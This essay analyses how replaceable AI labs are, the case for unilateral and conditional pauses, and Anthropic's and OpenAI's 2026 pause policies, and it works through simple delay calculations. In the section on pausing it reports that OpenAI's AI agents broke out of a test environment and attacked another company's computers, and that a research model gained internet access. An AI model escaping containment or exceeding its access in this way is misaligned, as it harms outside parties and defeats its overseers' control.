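One side thought the effect had been large but wouldn't be repeated. When few machine learning researchers took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously, people worried about its risks did only a small share of all AI research, but they made up a much larger share of those who believed in AGI and might start a company to build it. Belief in AGI is now common, so persuading one more person to work on AI safety should speed up the field much less.

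Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that safety-minded researchers are 3 percent of the field and all of them believe AGI is possible. They are 30 percent of the potential founders of an AGI lab when 10 percent of the field believes this, but 6 percent when half of the field does. Google and DeepMind were slow to build a model like GPT-3, which fits this side's account of the past.

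The other side replied that a few believers in AGI are still hard to replace. Many researchers now talk about AGI because it has become respectable, but these few try to work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like. They supply a roadmap that others follow, and often build what it describes. The main example was Anthropic, whose staff took ideas like recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) more seriously than most researchers did. On this view, that helped the company catch up with OpenAI and DeepMind from far behind.

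The example is suggestive, but Anthropic's founders had also helped to build GPT-3, so it is hard to separate the effect of their foresight from that of their experience. The claim that other researchers ignore recursive self-improvement is also out of date. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The people who think furthest ahead may still have an outsized effect, but getting ahead is harder now that the rest of the field is much better informed.

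A third position was that anyone who blames the community for the labs should also credit it for the movement to reduce catastrophic risks. Without the community, AI might have come later, but people would have been less prepared for it. This is a fair point, because imagining a world without the community means removing both effects. Whether the better preparation outweighs the earlier arrival depends on how long the delay would have been, and participants who thought the community had done much of the decade's important capabilities work expected a longer delay.

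### Pausing as a temporary removal

A pause removes a lab's effort from the field for a while, so the question is how much the field would slow, the reverse of what founders ask. The lab can move its employees to safety research or to its existing products, so they don't leave for rivals. The replacement fraction is therefore near zero, and a short pause can slow the field more per week than a permanent closure would once the staff had found new jobs.

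OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused because a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in training and evaluating its most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited internet access.

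Two simple calculations give different delays for an 11-day pause. If labs share ideas freely and OpenAI does a quarter of the field's work, the field loses a quarter of 11 days, or a little under 3 days. If the labs instead share nothing, only the leader's progress determines the date of the next record. In that case:

Delay to the frontier = shorter of the pause and the leader's lead

If the leading lab is three months ahead, an 11-day pause would delay the frontier by the full 11 days. A six-month pause would delay it by only three months, because a rival would then take the lead. Both figures are for a complete pause. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so the true delay from either pause was probably no more than a few days.

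### What Anthropic says about acting alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by PC Gamer that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense when "competitors are blazing ahead."

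Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. If other developers continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

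The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some cases. The most important involves a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or that plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

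The first commitment applies when a pause would delay the frontier most, and it lasts about as long as the delay can. But the commitment requires clear evidence that Anthropic may rarely have, since the average lag between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably a few months or less.

This policy is also in some tension with the race to the top. Anthropic justifies its existence partly by saying that rivals follow its example, and its refusal to promise a unilateral pause by saying that they might not. Both can be true if rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice but not those that require a lot. Amodei's September essay fits that pattern. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for anyone else, but said that limiting the pace of progress would require coordination across the industry and then between governments. He stressed that pacing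 doesn't mean halting model training. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

OpenAI's position has also moved. In June, when Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone (both reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. In his view, the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people need them for defense against other AI.

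### Whether going first could work

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as one in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, so a lab that slows down alone loses. But Anthropic has said, in a statement quoted by Lawfare, that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If it means this, Anthropic is in an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop as long as the others stop too. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs have signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, which suggests that many people inside the labs see the situation this way.

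Pausing first is more promising in an assurance game, because it gives the other labs evidence about what the first lab will do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a conditional pause, in which one lab stops its capabilities research on its own terms, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the others don't follow.

A rough calculation shows when this would be worth trying. Suppose that the lab waits 4 weeks for a response, and that if its rivals follow, they all pause for 26 weeks. Let p be the chance that they follow. If the lab values a week of delay for the whole industry as much as a week of its own lead, the pause is worthwhile when:

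26p > 4(1 − p)

This holds if the chance p is above 13 percent, or above 43 percent for a lab that values its own lead five times as much. Irving admits that companies seldom act on the kind of ambiguous evidence that such a plan produces. A rival could falsely claim to have slowed down, which is one reason to have outside evaluators inside every lab. Companies that agree to stop together may also worry about antitrust law, a problem that the Lawfare article argues policymakers should fix.

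Others want labs to stop regardless of what their rivals do. In late 2026 much of the debate was about SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes SURA but also wants a pause. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

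If both fail, Alexander wants to leave room for a plan in which those companies get as far ahead of everyone else as they can in building powerful AI, then use the lead to make it safer before releasing it. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to openly trying to win the race, since both sides think they are the good guys and should speed up.

A careful lab's lead depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose careless rivals would reach a dangerous level of AI in 30 months, and a careful lab gets there in 27.3 months by working 10 percent faster than they do. It then has 2.7 months for safety work. If the rivals notice and speed up by 5 percent, they arrive after 28.6 months, 1.4 months sooner than they would have, and the careful lab's lead shrinks to 1.3 months. The plan works much better if the careful lab can keep its progress secret, but secrecy is hard to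 combine with outside oversight.

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI startup Mechanize, makes a related argument against pausing now. Caution is expensive, so companies can be cautious only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders stopped, the trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one lab, but a weaker one to a conditional pause, which ends before the lab has used up its lead.

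If only American labs paused, the three-month lag of the best Chinese open-weight model suggests that Chinese labs would take the lead after about three months. But some Chinese labs rely on distilling American models, so a pause by every leading American lab could gain more time than the lag suggests. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could provide.

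### Who gains from a freeze

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the independent tests Amodei wants, and that the rules would suppress open-source models.

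This criticism doesn't apply to a lab that pauses alone, because its rivals get time to catch up. The effect of rules that bind everyone depends on their design. A ceiling on capability also lets followers catch up, whereas a limit on how fast each company may improve keeps the companies in the same order. Mandatory tests favor large companies if the cost is fixed. A $10 million test would take 0.1 percent of a $10 billion budget but 10 percent of a $100 million one. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens and letting one safety analysis cover a broad class of models, which would reduce small companies' disadvantage but not remove it.

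Entrenchment would also change later estimates of replaceability. If the rules kept new companies out, each remaining lab would become harder to replace, so AI would be delayed longer if one of them stopped. People who want slower progress might welcome that, but they would be relying on a few companies that had become very powerful.

### Learning from rivals' progress during a pause

The pauses of 2026 were much too short to measure OpenAI's replaceability directly. A longer pause might do so. If rivals kept advancing at the same pace while OpenAI was stopped, this would seem to show that the field could do without it.

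Models that rivals release during an 11-day pause come from work they began months earlier. The September pause was barely visible even in OpenAI's own output, since it published a large batch of mathematical results within a week of resuming. Its earlier ideas also remained available to everyone. A rival that expected OpenAI back within days had little reason to hire more people or change its plans.

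An 11-day pause would be too short to distinguish the effect from chance anyway. Suppose that other labs normally produce 20 notable advances a year, and that OpenAI's absence would immediately cut this by a quarter. In 11 days, researchers would expect to count 0.6 advances without a pause and 0.45 with one. To distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence, they would need a period long enough for about 64 advances at the normal rate, when the expected shortfall of 16 would be twice the standard deviation of 8. At 20 advances a year, the pause would have to last more than three years.

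Even a long pause wouldn't be a clean experiment, because the events that make one lab stop can also affect the others. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a lull in August, when Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back without any formal agreement. The labs might have been influencing each other, or reacting separately to the same security incidents and to the White House's plan to vet new models. Siegler also mentions more cynical explanations, including high costs and a shortage of computing power.

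During a pause of a few months, researchers could learn more from things that change quickly, such as whether rivals postpone training runs, order more chips or try to hire the paused lab's staff, and whether its customers switch to other models. Records made before the pause would be especially valuable. If each lab had given outside evaluators its training schedule, the evaluators could compare what the paused lab's rivals did with what they had planned.
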